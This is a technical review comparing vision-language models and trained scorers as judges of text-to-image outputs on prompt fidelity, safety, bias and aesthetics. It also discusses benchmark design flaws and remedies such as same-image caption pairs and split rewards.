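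A tie in best-of-n selection amounts to a random choice, so it seems fair to give it half a point. GPT-4o would then score about 67.7% on safety and BLIP-2 60.5%. On prompt fidelity, Gemini Ultra would score 68.5% and HPS-v2.1, a later version of HPSv2, 63.6%. Gemini Ultra would therefore lead on prompt fidelity and GPT-4o on the other two aspects, so the judges do specialise, but less than the table suggests.

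The accuracies with and without ties are sometimes inconsistent. Leaving out ties can only raise a judge's accuracy, yet on prompt fidelity Claude 3 Opus falls from 57.1% to 55.9% and the open model Qwen-VL-Chat from 52.1% to 31.6%, so the two columns can't both come from the same answers averaged in the same way. HPS-v2.1 lost much of its accuracy when Chen and colleagues raised the threshold for a tie, which they take as a sign of noise. But a scorer whose scores lie close together will tie more often at any fixed threshold, whether or not it is noisy.

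Excluding ties, the three scorers trained on votes, PickScore, HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward, all chose the unsafe image more often than the safe one. ImageReward chose the safe image only 38.7% of the time, even though its annotators had rated harmlessness as well as quality. One possible reason is that these scorers reward images for following the prompt, and an unsafe image follows an unsafe prompt more closely.

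GPT-4o's 98.7% on artifacts probably overstates its ability to detect them. A hand deliberately mangled with an inpainting model is easier to spot than one a good generator gets slightly wrong, and blur is rarely a problem with current generators. The version of the study that Chen and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 adds composition and "visualization" as perspectives, and GPT-4o was still the best judge on average.

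### How a judge can look unbiased by not discriminating

In the bias test, a judge gets a picture of a person and the name of an occupation or field of study, and scores how likely the person is to belong to it. The people pictured vary in age, race and gender, and for occupations also in nationality and religion. An unbiased judge should give them all the same score.

Chen and colleagues measure this in three ways. The first, in the last column of the table, is the share of picture pairs whose scores differ by less than a threshold. The other two use the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $n$ scores $s_i$:

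$$\text{NDS}=1-\frac{\sigma}{\mu},\qquad \text{GES}=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|s_i-s_j|}{2n^2\mu}$$

NDS stands for normalised dispersion score. GES is the Gini-based equality score, which treats the scores like incomes and subtracts their Gini coefficient from 1.

A judge that gives every picture the same score gets a perfect result on all three measures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM, leads the first measure, the share of pairs given near-equal scores, with 83.7%. But it also tied on about three quarters of the artifact pairs and got only half of the rest right, so it seems to have treated people equally because it scores most pictures about the same. PickScore judges artifacts well but has the lowest share of near-equal scores in the table (31.0%). A judge can do well on both, however. GPT-4 with vision gave near-equal scores to 79.0% of pairs and was right on 90.4% of the artifact pairs, even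 with ties counted against it.

Another problem with NDS and GES is that they change when every score shifts by the same amount. If three portraits score 1, 2 and 3, NDS is 0.59 and GES is 0.78. Adding 10 to every score raises them to 0.93 and 0.96. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so neither metric means much for PickScore or HPS-v2.1 unless someone first puts the scores on a common scale.

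### Tuning a generator on each judge's feedback

Accuracy on pairs matters here mainly because people use judges to train generators. Chen and colleagues tested that directly. They picked six judges, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on each one's feedback separately, and had people rank the six resulting generators on 100 prompts per perspective. These are the average ranks, where lower is better:

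| Source of feedback | Prompt fidelity | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | **2.35** | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | **2.10** |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | **1.64** | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4 with vision | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

A different judge ranks first in each column, and HPS-v2.1 ranks first on prompt fidelity but last on safety. Its safety ranking is consistent with its accuracy on safety when ties are excluded (41.3%, against 95.1% for Gemini Ultra). When ties are counted as errors, HPS-v2.1 looks slightly better than Gemini Ultra on safety, so that measure would have been a poor guide for choosing which judge to train on.

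The prompt-fidelity result is weaker. A strict ranking of six generators would average 3.5, but these ranks average 2.6, so the raters must often have given ties. The top four generators are within 0.27 of one another. When all six started from the same random seed, Gemini Ultra's generator ranked slightly ahead of HPS-v2.1's (2.15 against 2.21). With 100 prompts, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

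GPT-4o, which came second, second and first, is a reasonable choice for anyone who has to use a single judge. The training method also mattered, at least for weaker judges. In a separate comparison, switching from DPO to a form of reinforcement learning barely changed GPT-4o's average rank (2.20 to 2.28) but changed Claude 3 Opus's from 3.00 to 5.17.

### Image order and rating scales

In MJ-Bench, image order strongly affected some of the VLMs that compare two images at once. InternVL-Chat-1.5, an open VLM, was right on 75.8% of the prompt-fidelity pairs when the better image came first and on 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the opposite pattern, with 31.1% and 73.0%. Their average accuracies, about 55% and 52%, look mediocre but don't show that either model is biased toward one position.

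*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that judges scoring each image separately avoid the problem. It counts an exact tie as half a point, while MJ-Bench either gives a tie no points or drops the pair, so accuracies from different studies aren't directly comparable.

The rating scale can also matter. Chen and colleagues tried four numerical ranges and two sets of words such as "poor" and "outstanding". GPT-4o's accuracy on prompt fidelity stayed between 56.3% and 63.9%. A 0–10 scale worked best on average across all the VLMs. InternVL's accuracy changed the most, rising from 27.6% on a 0–5 scale to 75.8% on a 0–10 scale. But InternVL also scored 75.8% when the better image came first, so the order of the images may explain much of that increase.

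### Seven ratings of the same pair

MJ-Bench uses different images for each aspect, so it can't show how a judge's rating of a picture's anatomy relates to its rating of the same picture's style. Parthasarathy and colleagues collected seven ratings for every pair of images: aesthetic quality, artifacts, anatomy, compositional correctness, the presence of the right objects, style, and an overall verdict. The images came from 14 open generators, and raters answered each question on a five-point scale from one image to the other. The VLMs then answered the same questions.

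The table shows how closely their answers followed people's, as a Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none.

| Rating | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Right objects | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Compositional correctness | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Anatomy | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Artifacts | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Style | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Overall | 0.46 | 0.41 |

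Both models were most accurate at judging whether the right objects were present, which is close to what VLMs learn from captions. Both were least accurate on style, though Claude was almost as weak on aesthetic quality and GPT-4o on artifacts. Some of this weakness may be because raters often marked the questions about style and artifacts "not relevant", which left fewer and noisier ratings.

PickScore, a small CLIP model from 2023, had the highest correlation with people's overall verdicts (0.50). HPSv2 and ImageReward each reached 0.40, about level with Claude. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than PickScore (0.176 to 0.164) on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. PickScore gives only one number, so it can't rate anatomy separately, but on the overall verdict this small specialised scorer did about as well as a much larger general model.

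Neither judge came close to agreeing with the original raters as well as other people did. Only one person rated each pair in the main data, so we can't use those data to measure agreement between people. But college students also rated a subset. Their ratings correlated with those of the original raters, who were AI researchers, at 0.75 to 0.88 depending on the aspect, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.70. GPT-4o's highest kappa on any aspect was 0.23.

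The models' ratings of different aspects were also less closely related than people's. People who thought an image had better anatomy tended to see fewer artifacts in it, and their ratings of aesthetic quality and style were weakly related. GPT-4o's ratings on the six specific aspects were almost unrelated. Some of Claude's ratings were related, but not the same ones as people's. Its overall verdict depended heavily on whether the right objects were present, which mattered little to people.

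Parthasarathy and colleagues take this to mean that the models process images differently from people. They may well be right, but there are two more ordinary explanations. Noise weakens correlations, so if the true correlation between two aspects is 0.6 and half the variance in each set of ratings is noise, the observed correlation will be only 0.3. People may also have linked the aspects too strongly, since someone who has just called an image beautiful is likely to rate its hands too highly. A judge that rates each aspect without such spillover would be more useful for separating them, provided its individual ratings are accurate, but the table above suggests that the models' ratings weren't very accurate.

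The researchers built four artificial datasets to test the aspects in isolation. For anatomy, they used a 3D model to render 50,000 human bodies, half with normal joint angles and half with joints bent at impossible angles. A human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 52.0% and GPT-4o 51.6%, little better than chance. A VLM fine-tuned on the task reached only 57.6%.

The models' typical mistake was to call energetic poses impossible, such as a person running or kicking a football. When asked to state the joint angles first, they gave sensible angles, but their verdicts were no better (46% for Gemini and GPT, 54% for Claude). The models could apparently extract the relevant facts but not use them to judge whether a pose was physically possible.

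The other datasets were easier to learn. GPT-4o was 75.2% accurate at judging whether one household object was in the stated direction from another, compared with 91.2% for a fine-tuned model and 99% for the human. GPT-4o was 61.8% accurate at telling six styles apart, while a fine-tuned model reached 81.8%, slightly above the human's 79%. So training can fix some weaknesses easily, but it did little for anatomy in this experiment.

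GPT-4o scored 98.7% on artifacts in one study and 51.6% on anatomy in another. MJ-Bench shows the judge a distorted limb next to an intact one, so it only has to pick the worse one. The anatomy test shows it a single grey rendered figure, which it must judge against an absolute standard. In real use, a judge has to detect flaws such as a sixth finger in an otherwise good watercolour, and neither test quite matches that task. The wording of the question also affects accuracy, as Hong and colleagues showed with their artifact pairs.

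### Newer judges on harder pairs

All these VLMs are old by now. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu et al., December 2025) tests newer ones on images from stronger generators, including GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs. Three professional annotators compared the images in each pair, and the majority's overall preference counts as the correct answer.

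| Judge | Accuracy on text-to-image pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (best open VLM) | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so CLIPScore is indistinguishable from guessing and there is no clear order among HPSv3, PickScore and VQAScore. PickScore and GPT-4o are close together, as they were in Parthasarathy and colleagues' results, but here the best VLMs are well ahead of both.

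Training on votes helps when the starting model is the same. PickScore scores 7.6 points higher than CLIPScore, and UnifiedReward, a fine-tuned version of the small VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gets 59.8% where the original gets 50.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scorers fell behind because they learned from images of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. Scorers trained on votes do better on familiar data. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports that prompted VLMs can be up to 10% worse than these scorers on pairs from the datasets behind PickScore and HPSv3.

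The annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of the pairs, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to be about 21 points less accurate than a person, though the size of that gap depends on how Hu and colleagues chose the pairs. Before any person saw them, nine VLMs judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded every pair on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. This removes easy pairs and lowers the judges' accuracy. For example, if a judge got 70% on the remaining pairs and would have got 99% on the discarded ones, and 30% of all pairs were discarded, its accuracy on the full set would be 78.7%.

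The researchers also removed pairs on which the annotators had disagreed strongly or shown no clear preference, leaving about half of the rated pairs. This raises the human figure of 95.3%, since it removes most of the disagreement before the measurement. It probably raises the judges' figures too, because both people and judges are close to guessing on ambiguous pairs. Two people must therefore agree less than 95.3% of the time about two randomly chosen images.

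The first filter removed pairs on which the VLMs agreed, whether or not they were right. If nearly all nine overlooked a sixth finger and chose the image that had it, the filter removed that pair too. The benchmark could therefore understate how often VLMs miss the same flaws.

The judges were much less accurate when both images came from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators, but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. GPT-5 dropped from 75.6% to 66.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B from 71.0% to 59.1%. Two generators often differ in overall ability, which gives a judge a larger difference to detect. Best-of-n selection and GRPO compare images from a single generator, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for a reward model.

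Accuracy also varies with the source of the prompts, which came from five earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro ranged from 71.2% on prompts from WISE, which require knowledge about the world, to 80.1% on those from RealUnify. *AutoRubric-T2I* lists Qwen3-VL-32B at 59.0% on prompts from WISE and 68.3% on those from OneIG-Bench. WISE and RealUnify each supplied only about 100 pairs, so one judge's spread could be due to chance. But WISE was the hardest source for 12 of the 16 VLMs tested, perhaps because a judge has to work out what the image should show before checking it.

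Hu and colleagues also tested seven VLMs on best-of-n selection, with each VLM picking the best of eight images through a knockout tournament. VLMs that were more accurate on the benchmark picked images that scored higher on a separate test of prompt fidelity, with a correlation above 0.8. When GPT-5 picked the images, the score of the generator FLUX rose from 73% to 79%. Asking a judge the same question nine times and taking the majority answer helped much less. Averaged over all the benchmark's tasks, it added about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and nothing for Qwen3-VL, so the models must repeat most of their errors when asked again.

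Gemini 3 Pro led all four tasks in the benchmark, which is clear evidence that not every task needs its own judge. Besides leading on text-to-image, it scored 74.9% on edited images, 76.4% on answers that mix text with pictures, and 79.5% on visual reasoning. Given only a prompt and a rubric, it beat every specialised scorer in the text-to-image comparison by at least 14 points. In 2024 a team might reasonably have used HPS-v2.1 for one aspect and Gemini Ultra for another. By the end of 2025, one general VLM was the best available choice for overall preference, if the team could afford to run it.

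Gemini 3 Pro's lead is across tasks, though, rather than aspects of an image. The benchmark leaves out safety and bias and scores only overall preference, so Gemini 3 Pro could be weaker than another judge on anatomy and still come first. It also disagreed with the annotators on a quarter of the pairs, and on 30% when both images came from the same generator.

### Arena's reward model

Smaller models have improved too. *AutoRubric-T2I* keeps an 8-billion-parameter VLM unchanged and learns a weighted list of written criteria for it from just 256 preference pairs. Its project page reports 62.5% on the text-to-image part of the same benchmark, up from 59.4% when the same VLM simply compares the two images.

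Training on far more votes gives a larger gain. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by letting users vote between two anonymous answers, trained a text-to-image reward model on more than 3 million preference pairs. The model scores one image at a time. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, it beat the next-best judge of that type by more than nine points, in a field that included HPSv3, UnifiedReward, PickScore and VQAScore. If the runner-up was HPSv3 and it scored the 60.2% that Hu and colleagues measured, Arena's model is above 69%, about level with GPT-5. That would mean the older scorers are weak largely because of old data and small backbones, rather than because of a limit on what a scalar score can predict.

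Arena uses such models to rank new systems before enough people have voted. In a test on models released after April 2026, which were apparently text models, this ranking correlated with the one from live votes at more than 0.98. A judge can be wrong on a sizeable share of individual pairs and still rank whole systems almost perfectly, because errors that favour no particular system average out over thousands of prompts. Systematic errors remain, and a generator in training can learn to exploit them.

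Ban and colleagues, several of whom work at Arena, trained a later version of the reward model on 5 million votes, with a 27-billion-parameter VLM as its backbone. During training they slightly changed the images' brightness, contrast and colours and added noise, so that the score would depend less on these surface features. To test whether more votes made the judge a more useful reward, they tuned the generator FLUX.2 with versions trained on different numbers of votes, always alongside the same checklists. A VLM then compared the results with the original generator's images. The tuned generator won 53.7% of the time when the judge was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all 5 million.

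Even so, they describe preference votes as a poor guide to faults that are rare or specific to one prompt, such as a missing object. They say a reward model trained on millions of votes remains "largely blind" to these faults. Because such faults decide few votes, they also barely affect the model's accuracy on a benchmark of overall preference.

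## Why does one overall score lose information about the separate aspects?

Votes on pairs of images are a poor way to teach a judge about prompt fidelity, because the more attractive image often wins regardless of which one follows the prompt better. Ma and colleagues measured how often several judges matched people's choices on the HPSv2 test pairs. The LAION predictor matched 76.8% of them without using the prompt, compared with 65.1% for CLIP, which uses it. HPSv2, which was trained on votes from the same dataset, matched 83.3%. On the newer HPSv3 pairs, the LAION predictor matched 59.9% and CLIP 48.6%.

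The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The two judges were level on ImageReward's test pairs, and CLIP was four points ahead on PickScore's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the same two judges on the HPSv2 pairs in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, and the gap was only 72.6% to 71.2%, perhaps because they used a different version of CLIP. Still, judging by attractiveness alone matches most of the human choices on those pairs.

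Asking raters to judge quality instead of attractiveness only partly separates the two. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. They told everyone that all the faces were AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Some people ranked the faces by "fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Neither real photograph could contain a generation error, but both groups still tended to favour the one whose face they found more attractive, though the tendency was weaker in the fidelity group. Photographs of attractive people may also be better lit, which this design can't rule out.

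The scorers have learned the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and recorded how the scores changed. Of the 40, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and a scorer that Zhang and colleagues built, between 0.49 and 0.68. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. Most of the effect of a confounder like this is easy to remove once it has been identified and can be measured. A simple correction, fitted on 1,000 images, cut the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5. But the correction needs a separate measure of attractiveness and addresses only this shortcut.

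### Splitting the reward in two

Su and colleagues give a short derivation that covers all such shortcuts at once. Take the reward $r(x,c)$ for one image and average it over many prompts. The average doesn't depend on any particular prompt, so it reflects only the image. Whatever is left over depends on the prompt:

$$r_{\text{img}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[r(x,c)\big],\qquad \tilde r(x,c)=r(x,c)-r_{\text{img}}(x)$$

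In an ordinary preference pair, with two images and one prompt, the winner's lead over the loser is

$$\big[r_{\text{img}}(x_w)-r_{\text{img}}(x_l)\big]+\big[\tilde r(x_w,c)-\tilde r(x_l,c)\big]$$

and the Bradley-Terry loss is the same whichever bracket the lead comes from.

Suppose a scorer gives image A, the attractive picture with a single dog, 5.5 for the umbrella prompt and 7.5 for the same prompt with "one white dog" in it. The image-only part of A's score, averaged over just these two prompts, is 6.5, so the residual for the original prompt is −1. Image B, which is flat but correct, gets 5.0 and 3.0, so its image-only part is 4.0 and its residual is +1. The scorer does detect the missing dog, since the residuals favour B by 2 points, but the image-only parts favour A by 2.5, so A still scores 0.5 higher on the original prompt.

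During training, the image-only part of the score can also reduce how much the model learns about the residual. The strength of each update is proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the winner's lead. With no lead, this factor is 0.5. If aesthetic quality alone already gives the winners a lead of 2, it falls to 0.12, so the updates that could teach the model about dogs are only about a quarter as strong.

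Su and colleagues therefore turn the pair around. They use one image and two prompts, a correct one $c_w$ and an incorrect one $c_l$. The image-only part is now the same on both sides and cancels:

$$r(x,c_w)-r(x,c_l)=\tilde r(x,c_w)-\tilde r(x,c_l)$$

For image A, the correct prompt is "one white dog", and its score is higher by 7.5 − 5.5 = 2, however attractive the picture is. Adding any amount to $r_{\text{img}}$ would not change the loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by relating the image to the words. Su and colleagues call these pairs CrossPairs.

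### What training on votes does to a vision-language model

Su and colleagues also used pairs of this kind to test judges. They converted five existing benchmarks into same-image pairs and checked whether each judge gave the correct caption the higher score. Winoground's captions describe the same things in different arrangements, and WhatsUp's describe where objects are. PickScore's accuracy was 54.6% on Winoground and 50.6% on WhatsUp, little better than guessing, as one would expect from a version of CLIP.

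The results for VLMs are more surprising. The table's first column of figures shows accuracy at predicting votes on ImageReward's test pairs, and the last shows the average of all eight visual tests, four of which appear here. Su and colleagues scored the untrained VLMs by their probability of answering "yes", much as VQAScore does.

| Judge | Votes | Winoground | WhatsUp | Relations | Counting | Visual average |
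|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 89.4 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-2B, untrained | 55.3 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 60.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, trained on votes | 66.3 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, trained on votes and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 85.3 |

HPSv3 predicts votes 10.2 points better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but does worse on nearly all the visual tests. Su and colleagues give Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, but Ma and colleagues report that they built HPSv3 on the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of the gap may just be the difference between the two releases. The comparison is cleaner for the smaller Qwen3-2B, which Su and colleagues tested before and after training it on ImageReward's votes. Its visual average fell by 7 points and its WhatsUp accuracy by 18.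 SmolVLM2, a small VLM of a different design, lost 6.7 points on average.

However, the test compares scores for different captions, and training on votes doesn't determine how those scores compare. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions. If a scorer gives one caption higher scores than the other whatever the image, it will be right about one image and wrong about the other, even if it understands both. This pulls accuracy toward 50%. Some of the apparent loss of visual ability could therefore come from an arbitrary offset between captions, which would do no harm in best-of-n selection, where every candidate has the same prompt.

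Su and colleagues tried three standard ways to make the network forget less. First, they changed less of it, training only small added matrices (low-rank adaptation) or the last four layers. This preserved a little visual accuracy but lowered accuracy on votes somewhat. Stopping early wouldn't have helped, since the earlier checkpoints were even worse on the visual tests. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones didn't work either, since the merged models scored lower on the visual tests than a straight line between the two parent models' scores would predict.

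The third remedy was to drop the added scoring layer and train the VLM's own probability of answering "yes". The model kept most of its visual ability but predicted votes about 2 points less accurately. The formula may partly explain the drop, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, which limits the model's confidence in any vote to 73%. Someone who mainly cares about counts and positions might accept this loss.

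### Adding same-image pairs to the votes

Changing the data worked better. Su and colleagues made 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets, without any new human labels, and mixed them with ImageReward's 119,765 preference pairs. They created the incorrect captions by swapping attributes between objects, reversing relations such as left and right, or changing a count by one. For image B, an incorrect caption might describe a white umbrella and red dogs.

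The resulting model predicts votes as accurately as the one trained on votes alone (both 66.3%), and its visual average is almost back to that of the untrained VLM. Su and colleagues call this a Pareto improvement, a gain on at least one aspect with no loss on any other. That is right if all the visual tests count as one aspect, but the separate scores show losses as well as gains. The relations score fell from 78.9% to 74.5%, and the Winoground score recovered only about half of its loss, while the counting score ended up well above the untrained model's.

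CrossPairs does more than fix the offset between prompts. It also raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% on MJ-Bench's prompt-fidelity pairs, which compare two generated images for one prompt. Accuracy on actions rose by almost 7 points, although none of the added pairs were about actions. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from the extra visual data, regardless of how the network uses it. When Su and colleagues taught the same material as ordinary questions and answers, alongside the votes, the visual average was 82.2%, more than half the way from 78.4% to 85.3%.

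The model also helps generators follow prompts. Su and colleagues used it to pick the best of 50 images and scored the picks with GenEval. With SD-Turbo as the generator, its picks scored 64.5%, compared with 62.4% for the next best judge, HPSv3. With FLUX.1-schnell, they scored 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for the runner-up, plain CLIP. With only four images to choose from, the model's lead was too small to distinguish from noise.

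Reinforcement learning showed a larger difference. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds of training on the new model's scores. With rewards from the version without CrossPairs, GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% early in training to about 39%. The LAION predictor gave both tuned generators the same average score (6.42), so prompt fidelity improved without a measured loss in aesthetic quality. Su and colleagues ran the generator with few denoising steps and without the usual guidance toward the prompt, which left much room for improvement.

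These results suggest that a single score can take proper account of the prompt. HPSv3's score could probably reflect the prompt much better with different training data. Su and colleagues tested this on small models and about 120,000 votes, and leave open how many CrossPairs a dataset of millions would need.

### The weights behind the number

Better data can make the score respond to every aspect, but the score still has to combine them. Let image A have a prompt fidelity of 0.5 and an aesthetic quality of 0.9, and image B 1.0 and 0.4. If $w$ is the weight on prompt fidelity $f$, and aesthetic quality $b$ gets the rest, the overall score is

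$$s = w f+(1-w)\,b$$

| Weight on prompt fidelity | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

With a weight of 0.8, B wins easily, and with 0.3, A does. Both verdicts rest on the same, perfectly accurate measurements.

A reward model has no explicit $w$, but the votes it was trained on weight the aspects in much the same way, and those votes depend on what the annotators were told. PickScore's dataset comes from a website that asked users to click on the image they personally preferred. The instructions for the HPS series mentioned personal aesthetic appeal along with quality and the match to the prompt, while ImageReward's put the least emphasis on personal taste. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a dataset whose annotators ranked images on prompt fidelity and image quality, giving priority to quality. A team that uses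 one of these scorers adopts its implicit weights, probably without knowing what they are.

A scorer receives the prompt along with the image, so it can learn to weight the aspects differently for each prompt, such as by putting more weight on fidelity when the prompt specifies many colours and counts. In principle, this solves the problem of handling both strict and open prompts, but current scorers may not do this well. The hardest cases are prompts that ask for something most people find unattractive.

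Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 photo captions to ask for poor lighting, smudged shapes and other things that annotators usually mark down. They then used HPSv3 to compare an image that met the new request with a conventional one made from the original caption. In one example, the conventional image scored 14.56 and the requested one 11.89. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a probability of about 94% of preferring the wrong image. In another example, the conventional image scored 11.56 and the requested one 0.17. These are selected cases, but they show how large the error can be.

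Mannering and colleagues found something similar with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. With the generator PixArt-α, the average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and the faces' predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Poor weighting may not be the only cause. HPSv2.1 is a version of CLIP, so it may not handle the word "unattractive" properly, and a better backbone could help with that.

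Better training can't make one score fit users who disagree about the same prompt. Suppose 50 users weight prompt fidelity at 0.8 and another 50 weight it at 0.3. The first group votes for image B and the second for image A, so the best-fitting scorer gives both images the same score. Equal scores match the 50–50 vote exactly, but they make users look indifferent when all 100 have a clear preference. If the second group grows to 70 of the 100 users, A's score is higher by ln(70/30), about 0.85, and the 30 users who prefer B get the wrong image every time. To satisfy both groups, the scorer would need information about the user as an input.

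HPSv3's bell curves could at least record that people disagree about an image, but most of the disagreement never reached its training data. Ma and colleagues dropped the pairs on which annotators were divided and admitted only annotators who matched professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Guo and colleagues object that this removes the disagreement in which unconventional tastes would show up. They have a point, but the filters also exclude careless annotators, whose votes are hard to tell from unusual ones.

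### Equal scores, different faults

In the middle row of the table, both images score 0.70, although A needs a second dog and B needs better colours. Neither a person nor a training algorithm can tell from the score which image has which fault. If GRPO compared just these two images, both scores would equal the group's average, and the update would be zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well an overall score predicts ratings of the separate aspects. For 918,315 pairs, they had three annotators rate each image on aesthetic quality, detail, prompt fidelity and overall. PickScore matched the annotators' overall verdict on 69.5% of the test pairs and their verdicts on aesthetic quality and prompt fidelity on 70.9% each, but it matched only 56.7% on detail, which includes distorted hands and faces. PickScore's older training data doesn't explain this, because a model of the same design trained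 on the new dataset reached only 57.5%.

Judges designed for a single aspect did much better on that aspect than scorers trained on overall votes. The LAION predictor got 82.9% on aesthetic quality. On prompt fidelity, CLIP got 82.7%, while the best vote-trained scorer, ImageReward, got 75.3%. CLIP did far better here than on MJ-Bench, probably because most of these pairs compare two different generators, and some of the generators were weak. The results for HPS and HPSv2 agree to within 0.01 points in all four columns, which looks like a mistake, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

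### When extra detail lowers the score

Some ways of measuring prompt fidelity may work directly against aesthetic quality. A short prompt can't describe everything in a good picture. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP and the scorers built on similar models penalise an image for whatever the prompt leaves out, because it makes the image and the text less alike. They divide the information in an image $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and the rest, $I(v|t)$, and propose

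$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Suppose the umbrella prompt carries 100 units of information and the image contains all of them. If the image also has 100 units of extra detail, such as wet paving stones and reflections, the score is 0.71. With 300 units of extra detail, the score drops to 0.50, although the image still contains everything in the prompt. The formula is more of an analogy than a fact about CLIP, since Ba and colleagues don't derive it from CLIP's training.

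A test of this idea used 800 prompts. A language model added detail to them, and six generators made images from both versions. CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all gave lower average scores to the images from the detailed prompts for every generator. The LAION predictor gave those images higher average scores.

The scores consistently fall, but most of the drops are very small for the scorers trained on votes. PickScore's average for the generator SDXL fell from 21.85 to 21.79, which corresponds to about 48 votes in 100 for the richer picture under the Bradley-Terry formula. ImageReward's largest drop, from 0.19 to −0.08, came with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the six generators. An old generator given a long prompt is likely to leave out part of the user's original request, which a judge should penalise.

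Ba and colleagues' remedy is a pair of models. The first produces an "image-contained-text" (ICT) score, which measures how much of the prompt is in the image and ignores everything else. Its training labels start from CLIP's similarity but stop rising at a threshold $\theta$:

$$C(x,c)=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{CLIP}(x,c)}{\theta},\,1\right)$$

If $\theta$ were 0.35, similarities of 0.35 and 0.40 would both count as 1, and 0.28 would count as 0.8. The second model, called HP for "high preference", scores the image without the prompt. The final reward is the product of the two scores. Su and colleagues' derivation has a similar split, with one part that depends on the prompt and one that doesn't.

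The training data consist of 360,000 sets of three images. Two images in each set come from PickScore's dataset, where users had preferred one to the other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made the third from a more detailed prompt, and Ba and colleagues simply labelled it the best of the three.

This makes their overall accuracy hard to interpret. The product of ICT and HP ranks 88.8% of the test pairs correctly, against 79.0% for PickScore, but its whole advantage comes from pairs that include the third image, where it scores 100%. Nobody voted on those pairs, and ICT and HP could both have learned to recognise the style of the one generator that made all the third images. On the pairs that users did judge, PickScore ranks 74.8% correctly and the product 66.4%, though PickScore had the advantage of training on votes from the same source. PickScore also ranked the third image above the users'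 favourite in 75.4% of cases, so it can't be penalising rich images very heavily.

The human comparison of tuned generators is better evidence. Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo by backpropagating each reward, and ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts. The generator tuned on the product of ICT and HP beat the untuned one in 67.3% of comparisons and a PickScore-tuned one in 71.4%. Against the untuned generator, the one tuned on HP alone won 70.9% of comparisons, and the one tuned on ICT alone won 56.2%. Most of what the annotators liked therefore seems to come from HP, which ignores the prompt. On GenEval, tuning on ICT raised the score from 0.69 to 0.71, while tuning on PickScore lowered it to 0.66.

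Multiplying the scores still has the weighting problem. With the numbers used earlier, image A gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and image B gets 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40, so the picture with the missing dog scores higher. Multiplying does guarantee that an image with no prompt fidelity scores zero, which a weighted sum doesn't.

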